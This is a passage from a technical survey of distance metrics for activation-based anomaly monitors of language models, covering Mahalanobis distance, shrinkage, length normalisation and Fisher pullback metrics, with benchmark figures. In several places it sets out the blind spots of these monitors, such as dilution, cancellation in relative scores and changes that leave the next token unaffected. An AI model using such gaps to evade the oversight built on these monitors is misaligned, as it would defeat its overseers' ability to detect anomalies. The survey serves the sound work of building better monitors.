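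These errors also make new inputs look more anomalous than they are. The average squared distance of the reference activations from their own mean is exactly d. For new Gaussian inputs from the same source, with n = 2d, the average is about 2d. In high dimensions, a threshold set on the reference activations would therefore flag almost every new normal input. For this reason, Min and colleagues score each calibration example with a detector fitted to the others.

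Shrinkage reduces the errors by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + αλ̄I

Here λ̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Each variance λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αλ̄. A direction with an estimated variance of zero therefore gets αλ̄, and the matrix has an inverse. At α = 1, the score is Euclidean distance from the mean, up to a constant factor.

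In the tests by Talur and colleagues, a fixed α of 0.1 gave these results:

| Reference examples | AUROC without shrinkage | AUROC with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (3 kinds of request, 5 each) | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| 60 (12 kinds, 5 each) | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| 1,500 (150 kinds, 10 each) | 0.961 | 0.961 |

Shrinkage helped greatly when data were scarce and made no difference with 1,500 examples. The diagonal version did nearly as well on the two small sets, with 0.948 and 0.939. Sample size may explain why Li and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, since their 1,000 sentences supplied about 15,000 token activations, roughly 20 per dimension. The correlations seem worth using only when there are enough data to estimate them.

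The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates from the data the α that minimises the expected squared error in the covariance matrix Σ. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a score from six measured features and 150 rows of data, and in one case the method gave an α of 0.79. The score was nearly the same with Euclidean distance (−0.149) and Mahalanobis distance (−0.147), as expected with α so close to 1. Because the method minimises error in Σ but a detector uses Σ⁻¹, the resulting α may not be the best one for detection. In tests by Talur and colleagues, the method did about as well as the fixed α of 0.1.

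Shrinkage toward the average variance can work badly in models with massive activations. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000,000 and each of 999 others has a variance of either 1 or 0.01. The average is about 1,000, so α = 0.1 adds about 100 to the variance of every direction. Directions whose variances differed a hundredfold now differ by about 1%, and the score weights all 999 almost equally, as Euclidean distance would. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinking largely prevents this if the huge variance is concentrated in a few coordinates.

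Truncation, the other common fix, computes the distance using only the k directions with the largest variance. This drops the worst-estimated directions, but it also misses any anomaly that appears only in them. *TrajGuard* combines truncation and shrinkage by first projecting activations onto their leading principal components and then shrinking the covariance matrix in that smaller space.

Both repairs break the exact invariance proved above. Shrinkage mixes in an identity matrix defined in the current coordinates, and stretching the space can change which directions have the largest variance.

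### Dilution in high dimensions

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, Mahalanobis distance can miss a large change in one direction, because it adds up the deviations in all directions and the ordinary variation in thousands of others can hide the change.

For Gaussian data, the squared distance of a normal input is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Its mean is d and its standard deviation is √(2d), or 4,096 and about 90 when d = 4,096. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 4,307.

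Shifting an activation by s standard deviations along one direction adds s² to the average squared distance. The monitor therefore catches the shift about half the time when s² equals the gap between the mean and the threshold. That gap is about 211, so s ≈ 14.5. A monitor that measured only this direction would catch half of such shifts at 2.6 standard deviations.

Using fewer directions makes a shift easier to detect if they include the direction of the shift. With 32 dimensions, the mean squared distance is 32 and the 1% threshold is about 53.5, so s² has to reach about 21.5, a shift of about 4.6 standard deviations. Choosing the 32 dimensions at random would make the shift harder to detect, because they would contain on average only 1/128 of the squared shift. The shift would then typically have to reach about 52 standard deviations.

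The full distance has an advantage when a change is spread across many directions. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions also adds about 211 to the squared distance, so the monitor detects it half the time, even though no single direction looks unusual. The loss from dilution also grows slowly with d, because the shift needed along one direction rises roughly with the fourth root of d.

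Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated this problem in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using 1,024 dimensions, only one of which separated normal from anomalous points. In that dimension, the anomalies lay eight standard deviations beyond the nearest normal class, so it alone was enough to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance across all 1,024 dimensions had an AUROC of 0.83, as the arithmetic above predicts.

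Collecting more reference data would not fix this. In simulations for *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021), irrelevant variables masked the anomalies even when the Mahalanobis detector used the true mean and covariance matrix.

### Which directions carry the signal

Truncation reduces dilution only if anomalies show up in the directions it keeps, and experiments on image classifiers differ on which directions those are. Kamoi and Kobayashi reused Lee and colleagues' house-number test, with a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Classification accuracy was 94.1% using only the nine directions with the most variance, and 20.5% using only the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detection, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.881 for the top nine. All 512 together gave 0.939, and Euclidean distance, which the high-variance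 directions dominate, gave 0.893. So in this case the advantage of Mahalanobis distance came from directions that were hardly needed for classification.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite when the foreign images looked more like the normal ones. Their classifier sorted photographs into 100 categories, and the foreign images came from ten others. The two groups differed mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.80, and removing the top directions lowered it.

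The best directions to use depend on the model as well as the anomaly. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested a range of image models by adding directions one at a time. Some models performed best with only a few directions, while others needed nearly all of them. One did best using only the half of the directions with the least variance.

For language models, Min and colleagues report that the most telling anomalies lie in low-variance coordinates, which would be a reason not to truncate. No distance fitted only to normal data can be best for every kind of anomaly, so anyone who truncates is guessing which kind will occur.

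### Class-conditional and relative distance

Lee and colleagues designed their version for classifiers, whose features form one cluster per class. It uses a separate mean μ_c for each class c and scores an input by the nearest one:

score = the smallest value over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

All classes share one Σ, which measures the spread around the class means. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data would also count the gaps between clusters as spread, so it would have the same weakness as a single centroid.

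Lee and colleagues justify the shared Σ by comparison with a softmax classifier. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for all classes and cancels when we compare their probabilities. The remaining expression is linear in h, as in a softmax classifier. They conclude that the features of a trained classifier might follow such a distribution. This argument is only suggestive, because features with other distributions can produce the same softmax probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi object that classifier features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, a pattern that one shared matrix can't describe.

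The benefit of class means depends on how similar the foreign data are to the normal data. With house numbers as the foreign data, Kamoi and Kobayashi got an AUROC of 0.939 with either class means or a single Gaussian. In the harder test with 100 categories, the single Gaussian scored 0.529, barely above chance, and class means raised this to about 0.75.

Lee and colleagues also refined the method in two ways. They combined scores from several layers, using weights learned from validation examples, and they shifted each image slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, which widened the gap between normal and foreign images. These refinements raised the AUROC on the house numbers from 0.939 to 0.991. Kamoi and Kobayashi also reached 0.991 by adding the same refinements to a single Gaussian, so the gain in that test came from the refinements rather than the class means.

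A language model monitor usually has no classes, but it could look for clusters in the reference set. Li and colleagues tried this by fitting several Gaussians instead of one. Eight Gaussians raised accuracy on sentence pairs from 83.0% to 84.9%, but sixteen lowered it to 82.7%.

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced, is a remedy for dilution. It subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to all the data without class labels:

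relative score = the smallest value over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c) − (h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀)

In directions where the classes don't differ, both Gaussians have nearly the same mean and variance, so the two terms cancel and only the directions that separate the classes contribute. Up to constants, the score compares how likely the activation is under the best-fitting class with how likely it is under the background. In the simulation with 1,024 dimensions, this score raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

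The largest improvement for models trained from scratch was on DNA sequences, where a network trained on ten classes of bacteria had to detect sequences from 60 others. The relative score raised the AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690. The plain score's AUROC had reached 0.662 early in training and then fell as the classifier improved, while the relative score's AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy. For the classifier with 100 categories, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. For BERT, an early language model, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests to an assistant from 0.755 to 0.920.

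That last result is for BERT before fine-tuning on the requests. After fine-tuning, the plain score reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, which would leave little for the relative score to cancel. The DNA task was an exception, with a gain of 16 points even after fine-tuning.

The cancellation can hide anomalies. In the simulation, an anomaly that moved 20 standard deviations along one of the shared directions would add about 400 to both terms and almost nothing to their difference, so the relative score would miss it. Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal for house numbers in such directions. The method also needs two different Gaussians, so without classes, a language-model monitor would need a second, broader reference set to serve as the background.

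### Normalising length

Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced this difference to the length of the feature vectors.

In high dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian distribution all have nearly the same length. If each of 1,024 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the typical length is 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. In SwinV2-B, a classifier with 1,024 features, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both between and within classes. The features also had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Some classes were much more spread out than others, so a single covariance matrix Σ is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

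As a result, long feature vectors got high scores and short ones got low scores, largely regardless of whether the image was normal or foreign. Müller and Hein confirmed this by changing only the length of the foreign images' feature vectors. The detector caught every foreign image when they doubled the length and missed every one when they halved it. It also accepted a vector of zeros as normal. This explains why earlier detectors missed plain black or single-colour images, which produce short feature vectors.

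Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, both in the reference set and at test time, and then compute the class-conditional distance as before. On SwinV2-B, this made the classes' spreads more similar and the features more nearly Gaussian. On 17 sets of artificial images such as noise, the unnormalised score failed on 10 sets with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based model, while the normalised score failed on none with either model.

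The main test covered 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and five sets of foreign images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the plain score missed an average of 42.5% of the foreign images and the normalised one missed 34.9%. Normalising helped 41 of the 44 models. For one model, the share missed fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which accounts for more than one percentage point of the average gain. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe called augreg, which produces features of nearly constant length, so normalising had little to correct.

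Janiak and colleagues tested 15 image models, including several that had no final training on ImageNet, on the same five sets. The averages below are the percentages of foreign images missed at a 5% false positive rate.

| Score | Müller and Hein, 44 models | Janiak and colleagues, 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 42.5 | 41.5 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Class-conditional, length-normalised (Mahalanobis++) | 34.9 | 39.2 |
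| Relative, length-normalised | 38.9 | 36.8 |

Normalising lowered the average in both studies, but by much less in the smaller one, where it gave worse results for 4 of the 15 models. The relative score did better in the smaller study. Its largest gains there were on models that had not had the final training, which fits what Ren and colleagues saw with BERT.

Janiak and colleagues also tried dividing the features by a power of their length, ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves them unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between models and datasets and was sometimes negative. Choosing it with hindsight for each case reduced the average for the class-conditional score to 35.8%. A regression that predicted β from the shape of the normal data reached 37.5%, but they had trained it on other sets of foreign images, so this method needs more than normal data.

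Dividing states by their length may help less in language models. Guda found that residual-stream states had very similar lengths, and if that holds at the monitored layer, the division will change little.

Normalising also loses the exact invariance of Mahalanobis distance, because it divides by Euclidean length, which depends on the coordinates. For example, dividing by length shortens the activation (1, 1) by a factor of about 1.4 and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold beforehand turns (1, 1) into (10, 1), which the division shortens by a factor of about 10, but (0, 1) still doesn't change. Recomputing Σ can't undo this, because the division shortens each activation by a different factor. Rotations don't change lengths, so they don't affect the normalised score. An uneven stretch can change how the score ranks the same inputs, even though the network's behaviour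 hasn't changed.

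## Fisher-based distance: letting the model's output set the scale

Fisher-based distance weights each direction by how much a change along it affects the model's output. Mahalanobis distance takes its scale from the spread of normal activations, so it gives two directions the same weight if normal inputs vary equally along them, even if one determines the next word and the other has no effect on it.

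The idea comes from work on training neural networks. An ordinary training step limits how far the network's parameters move, so its effect depends on arbitrary choices about how to express them. Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient instead limits the change in the network's output distribution. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (Ollivier, 2015) extended this approach to the activity of individual units, which it treats as a quantity with no preferred numerical form. Under such a measure, a network learns in the same way whether its units use the tanh or logistic function. A monitor can apply this kind of measure to a trained model.

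### The metric at the last hidden state

The derivation is simplest for the last hidden state h, taken after the final normalisation and just before the unembedding matrix. Let wᵢ be the matrix's row for token i. The token's logit is wᵢ·h, and the softmax function gives it the probability

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h − F(h)), where F(h) = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

Now move h by Δ, which changes the output distribution from p to q.

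1. Taking logarithms gives ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = F(h + Δ) − F(h) − wᵢ·Δ.
2. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over all tokens, weighted by p. So KL(p‖q) = F(h + Δ) − F(h) − w̄·Δ, where w̄ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ is the average row.
3. The first derivative of F is w̄. Its second derivative is the covariance matrix of the rows under the current prediction, H = Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ.
4. A Taylor expansion of F(h + Δ) therefore begins F(h) + w̄·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. The first two terms cancel against those in step 2, which leaves KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

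The formula in step 2 is exact for changes of any size, and the approximation enters only in step 4. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, build on the exact formula, in which the KL divergence is the gap between F and its tangent at h. They argue that two hidden states should count as close when the model's outputs for them are close.

The change in token i's logit is wᵢ·Δ, and ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the softmax output doesn't change.

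H is also the Fisher information matrix of the output. That matrix is defined as the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of ln pᵢ with respect to h. Mabrok shows that g = wᵢ − w̄, which gives the same H.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and predicted probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The average row is (0, 0.02). The variance of the first coordinate is 0.98, because it is 1 or −1 for the first two tokens and averages zero. The variance of the second is 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so

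H = diag(0.98, 0.0196)

A step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.98 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0049 nats, and the same step along the second changes it by about 0.0001 nats. The first step shifts probability between the two likely tokens. The second has little effect because it raises the logit of a very unlikely token.

The approximation can be very inaccurate for large steps. The hidden state behind these probabilities is roughly (0, −3.2). Moving it by 5 along the second axis raises the third token's probability from 2% to 75%. The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.245 nats for this step, but the exact value is 1.27. Along the first axis, the formula overestimates the divergence, giving 0.49 nats for a step of 1 when the exact value is 0.43.

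### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Most monitors read an earlier layer, where a change δ passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the output. Let J be the Jacobian of the last hidden state with respect to the monitored activation. A small change δ then moves the last hidden state by about Jδ, and substituting this for Δ gives

KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

This G is the pullback Fisher metric. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. The paper notes that G equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix from optimisation theory, a standard approximation to the curvature of a network's loss. G depends only on the model and its current input, so a monitor can compute it without labels or reference data.

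The later layers can reverse the ranking of directions by their effect on the output. In the three-token example, suppose these layers divide the first coordinate by ten and multiply the second by ten, so that J = diag(0.1, 10). Then G = diag(0.0098, 1.96), and a step of 0.1 in the earlier layer changes the output distribution by about 0.00005 nats along the first axis and 0.0098 nats along the second.

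Cain's reparameterisation argument doesn't apply to this measure, because replacing h by Ah turns δ into Aδ and J into JA⁻¹, which leaves Jδ and therefore the Fisher length unchanged. The monitor computes G from the network, so it doesn't have to re-estimate anything from reference data, as it would for Mahalanobis distance.

Some uses of G lose this protection against dependence on coordinates. Steering requires an inverse of G, and since G is nearly singular, practitioners first add a small matrix to it, often a multiple of the identity. Picozzi recomputed steering directions under a family of reparameterisations. The results matched the originals to within 10⁻¹² when the added matrix was transformed with the coordinates, but differed substantially when it was reset to the identity. A monitor doesn't need the inverse, but its score would again depend on the coordinates if a designer added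 αI to G to make the score also respond to directions that don't affect the output.

### Chentsov's theorem

The Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities is an alternative to Fisher information for measuring a change in the output. Cavanagh and colleagues build a pullback metric from this distance for comparison.

Chentsov's original theorem gives a reason to prefer the Fisher metric. For distributions over finitely many outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under all sufficient statistics (Dowty, 2017, *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*). A sufficient statistic is a summary of the outcome that keeps everything useful for telling the distributions apart.

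For example, suppose a vocabulary has separate tokens for "color" and "colour", and every distribution being compared splits the word's total probability between them 70 to 30. The spelling then gives no information about which distribution produced the word, so merging the two tokens shouldn't change any distances. Now suppose the word's total probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11. In probability coordinates, the squared Fisher length of a small change is the sum of (change in pᵢ)²/pᵢ.

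| Contribution to squared length | Tokens merged | Tokens separate |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.007² + 0.003² = 0.000058 |
| Fisher | 0.01²/0.10 = 0.001 | 0.007²/0.07 + 0.003²/0.03 = 0.001 |

The Euclidean figure depends on how the vocabulary divides up words, and the Fisher figure does not.

*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) gives a related version of the theorem, in which the Fisher metric is the only metric on finite outcome spaces, again up to a constant factor, that never increases when a random process blurs outcomes together.

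These versions consider all distributions over a set of outcomes, so a smaller family could still have another natural metric of its own. A language model's outputs form such a family, because they include only the distributions that a hidden state with d coordinates can produce. Dowty rules out another natural metric for exponential families, which include softmax outputs. The proof requires invariance under fewer summaries, but it also requires the squared length to be n times as large for n independent draws as for one.

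The theorem is about distances between output distributions, and it does not show whether the next-token distribution is the right thing to monitor. The metric also does not depend on what tokens mean. If "Yes" and "no" start with equal probability, moving a small amount of probability from "yes" to "Yes" has the same Fisher length as moving it from "yes" to "no".

### The measured shape of G

Euclidean distance would be a good substitute for Fisher distance if G were close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by computing all 768 eigenvalues of G in 100 contexts at each of four layers. The median distance between G and the closest multiple of the identity was 97.8% to 99.6% of G's size.

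These percentages are less extreme than they sound. A metric that weighted a tenth of the directions equally and ignored the rest would already be 95% away from any multiple of the identity. The measured values correspond to weighting about 6 to 34 of the 768 directions equally and ignoring the rest.

Effective rank describes the shape more directly. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives a set of fractions, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy. It equals d if all directions have equal weight, and 1 if a single direction has all the weight.

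| Model | Layer | Median effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (d = 768) | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B (d = 4,096) | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% |
| | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B (d = 4,096) | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% |
| | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% |

The figures for the two larger models are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 Small. The full matrix required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues looked only within an estimated subspace of the 50 most important directions, where the effective rank cannot exceed 50. The concentration is probably still real. If the true effective rank within the subspace were 4 and a tenth of the total weight were spread evenly over 4,000 directions outside it, the effective rank would rise only to about 11, or 0.3%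 of the width.

The weight is concentrated in a few directions because the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens. H is a covariance of the unembedding rows weighted by probability, so tokens with negligible probability contribute almost nothing. If two tokens shared all the probability, the only direction with non-zero weight would be the difference between their rows. In a comparison of 14 models, Picozzi found that the concentration of the token probabilities was a better predictor of how many directions mattered than a formula that also used the positions of the rows. The rows did help to predict how quickly the eigenvalues fall. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the twentieth was about half the tenth. These measurements were taken at the output, after standardising the unembedding rows.

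In GPT-2 Small, the concentration was stronger in earlier layers. Each layer that the metric passes back through can stretch some directions and shrink others. These effects can compound across layers, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

The shape also varies with context. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the contexts had effective ranks from 52 to 154. The overall size of G varies too, because the same change in hidden state changes the output less when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, H is proportional to p₁p₂, which is 0.25 when both are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. The same step in the last hidden state is therefore five times as long in the uncertain context as in the confident one. A monitor that uses one threshold for all contexts may raise more alarms where the next word is uncertain, even if nothing is wrong.

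### Directions of almost zero length

A strict mathematical distance is zero only between identical points. Fisher length can also be zero between different points, so Cavanagh and colleagues describe it as a seminorm.

Few directions have a length of exactly zero at a single token position. Mabrok shows that the rank of H can be as high as min(d, V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size, so a model with 768 coordinates and 50,257 tokens can have no zero directions. The final normalisation adds one because it removes the activation's overall scale, and LayerNorm adds a second because it also removes the mean coordinate. Wang and colleagues point out that the normalisations inside earlier layers don't add zero directions in this way, because the residual stream carries the original vector past them.

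Far more directions have a Fisher length that is tiny but not zero. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of G fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Fisher length scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so a step along one of the weaker directions must be over a thousand times longer than a step along the strongest to have the same Fisher length.

Fisher distance is useful for monitoring because it gives almost no weight to most of the directions whose ordinary variation dilutes a Mahalanobis score. But it misses unusual changes that don't affect the next token, like b in the earlier toy example.

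### Turning a local metric into a score

G describes small steps around one activation, but a monitor has to compare activations that may be far apart. Cavanagh and colleagues set out three ways to do this. They apply them to token vectors at the model's input, but the formulas also work for activations. For two activations u and v with difference δ = v − u:

- The one-endpoint length uses the metric at u, √(δᵀG(u)δ).
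- The two-endpoint length is the average of √(δᵀG(u)δ) and √(δᵀG(v)δ).
- The path-integrated length averages √(δᵀGδ) over the whole straight line from u to v, in practice by evaluating G at several points along it.

A fourth option compares the two output distributions directly, using the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1, so every distribution corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The sum Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is the cosine of the angle between the points for p and q, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice that angle.

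For the step of 5 along the second axis in the three-token example, the options give quite different answers:

| Measure | Length |
|---|---|
| One endpoint, metric at the start | 0.70 |
| One endpoint, metric at the end | 2.16 |
| Two endpoints | 1.43 |
| Path-integrated | 1.81 |
| Fisher–Rao distance between outputs | 1.81 |

The one-endpoint length requires G at only one of the two activations, but it isn't symmetric. Going from u to v gives 0.70 and going from v to u gives 2.16, because the output is much more sensitive once the third token is likely. This length also relies most heavily on the small-step approximation. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which that approximation is guaranteed to be accurate. In their tests on small artificial models, typical steering steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than this radius. The steering directions were still almost exactly right,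 but a monitor relies on the predicted size of the change, and there is no similar evidence that the size is accurate. The radius is conservative, so the formula may remain useful beyond it.

The two-endpoint length is symmetric, but it still misses anything that happens between the endpoints. It can also violate the triangle inequality, meaning that going from u to v through a third point can be shorter than going directly.

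The path-integrated length accounts for how the Fisher metric varies along the path, so it requires more computation. The straight line is usually not the shortest path by this measure, so its length is an upper bound on the shortest-path length. The straight-line length can violate the triangle inequality too.

The straight line can also pass through outputs that neither endpoint would produce. At the last hidden state, the midpoint of the line has probabilities proportional to √(pᵢqᵢ), which favours tokens that are plausible at both endpoints. Suppose one state gives three tokens probabilities of 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1. At the midpoint, the third token has a probability of 63%. The path-integrated length is at least 3.32, while the Fisher–Rao distance is 2.82. Park and colleagues observed this effect in real models, where the midpoint between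 a state that predicted "Paris" and one that predicted "Berlin" favoured words that suited both contexts, such as "the". In the table above, the two measures agree only because the step leaves the ratio between the first two tokens unchanged, which makes the straight line the shortest path.

The Fisher–Rao distance between outputs is a true distance because it is symmetric, is zero only when the distributions are equal, and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is exact for large changes and requires no Jacobian. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) relates it to the KL divergence by showing that Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is at least e^(−KL/2). A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small Fisher–Rao distance. The reverse isn't true, because the KL divergence grows without limit as q's probability for a token with nonzero probability under p approaches zero, while the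 Fisher–Rao distance never exceeds π.

The drawback is that this measure no longer uses the internal state. Two activations that lead to the same next-token distribution are at distance zero, however differently the model arrived at them, and the score is the same whichever layer is being monitored. The distance can also saturate at its maximum, π. If one prompt leads almost certainly to one word and a second prompt to another, the distance is close to π whether the prompts have similar topics or nothing in common.

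### A metric averaged over reference prompts

All of these measures compare two states. To compare a new activation with a whole reference set, a monitor could compute G for each reference prompt in advance, average the results into a single matrix Ḡ and use the score

d² = (h − μ)ᵀḠ(h − μ)

This has the same form as Mahalanobis distance, with Ḡ in place of Σ⁻¹, and requires no Jacobian for the new input. Picozzi averaged the metric over four reference prompts, for steering, not detection. Measured by KL divergence, changes designed with this average disturbed the model's continuations of those four prompts about 3 to 6 times less than changes designed with Euclidean distance. That result is not enough for an anomaly monitor, which has to judge inputs unlike those in the reference set.

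Averaging discards the metric's dependence on context. A direction that affects the output for the new input but for none of the reference prompts has almost no weight in Ḡ. The average also gives more weight to contexts in which the model is uncertain, because their metrics are larger.

Another problem is that Ḡ does not measure how much normal activations vary. Ordinary prompts lead to very different next words, so their activations may lie far from μ in the directions that Ḡ weights most. Suppose Ḡ gives two directions the same weight of 0.09, and normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Normal inputs then add an average of 9 to the squared score through the first direction. An activation ten standard deviations out along the second adds only 0.09, so the monitor would not flag it. In the squared Mahalanobis distance, these contributions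 would be 1 and 100.

One possible compromise is to keep only the leading directions of Ḡ and compute Mahalanobis distance within them. The score would ignore directions that hardly affect the output on reference prompts and scale the others by their normal spread, but it would miss anomalies outside the chosen directions.

### A fixed metric from the unembedding matrix

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a metric that needs neither reference prompts nor a Jacobian. The paper starts from Cain's difficulty, applied to the last hidden states and the unembedding rows, where training does not determine which angles and lengths are meaningful.

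Park and colleagues solve this by requiring that concepts which can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to, correspond to perpendicular directions. They assume that the values of any two such concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Under this assumption, the covariance matrix C of the unembedding rows, with every token counted equally, determines the metric up to d free scaling factors. Setting all the factors to 1 gives C⁻¹ as the metric for comparing unembedding rows. They say that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

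In a test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 27 concepts, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under this metric. Many of the exceptions made sense, such as overlaps among the directions for different pairs of languages.

The matching metric for hidden states is C, not its inverse, because the logit wᵢ·h has to stay the same when the rows and the hidden states change coordinates together. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) writes the metric as a whitening step that multiplies each unembedding row by C^(−1/2). The corresponding step multiplies each hidden state by C^(1/2). A monitor that applied C^(−1/2) to hidden states by mistake would shrink the directions that affect the logits most.

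The squared length of a change Δ in the last hidden state is therefore ΔᵀCΔ. This equals ΔᵀHΔ for a model that considers every token equally likely. With N tokens and pᵢ = 1/N, the formula for H becomes

H = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

where w̄ is now the plain average of the rows, and this is the definition of C. In the three-token example, C = diag(0.667, 0.222).

Trained models almost never make uniform predictions. With the earlier probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the correct matrix was H = diag(0.98, 0.0196), so C gives the second direction about 11 times the weight it should have. In a real vocabulary, C weights tens of thousands of tokens that are nearly impossible in the current context as heavily as the few plausible ones. C can still improve on Euclidean distance at the last hidden state with little computation, since it accounts for which directions can move the logits and,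 unlike Euclidean distance, doesn't depend on the coordinates. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work. There, C would have to pass back through the Jacobian as H does, giving JᵀCJ, and the metric would again depend on the input.

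## Which distances follow changes in the output distribution

A Fisher-based distance matches the change in a model's output by construction, but only when the change in its internal state is small. A monitor may compare states that are far apart, so it needs a distance that also ranks larger changes by their effect on the output. Few experiments test whether distances do this, and the most thorough one tests the vectors at a model's input rather than its hidden activations.

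### Rewording a prompt by one token

Cavanagh and colleagues used their 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, each with 50 one-token rewordings. Each message and its rewordings make 51 prompts, or 1,275 pairs. For every pair, they computed the symmetric KL divergence between the two next-token distributions and several distances between the token vectors at the input. They then calculated the rank correlation between each distance and the divergence. This correlation is 1 if the distance and the divergence put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the correlations averaged over the 200 messages.

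| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pulled-back Euclidean, one endpoint | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Pulled-back Euclidean, two endpoints | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Pulled-back Euclidean, along the path | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Fisher, one endpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, two endpoints | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

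The low scores for Euclidean and cosine distance are partly due to how Cavanagh and colleagues built the data. They replaced each token with one of its nearest neighbours, so all the edits were about the same size. Within a family, the standard deviation of the Euclidean distances was only 15% to 19% of their mean, while the effects on the output varied widely. Euclidean distance would probably do better on a mixture of very small and very large edits.

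Most of the improvement comes from the Jacobian rather than the Fisher metric. The pulled-back Euclidean distance also uses the Jacobian to map a change in internal state to a change in the output probabilities, but it measures that change with plain Euclidean distance. Along the path, it achieves about 95% of the Fisher metric's gain over ordinary Euclidean distance in both models. Measuring the effect by KL divergence also slightly favours the Fisher metric, which approximates that divergence. When Cavanagh and colleagues instead measured the effect by the Euclidean distance between final hidden states, a pulled-back Euclidean distance did best.

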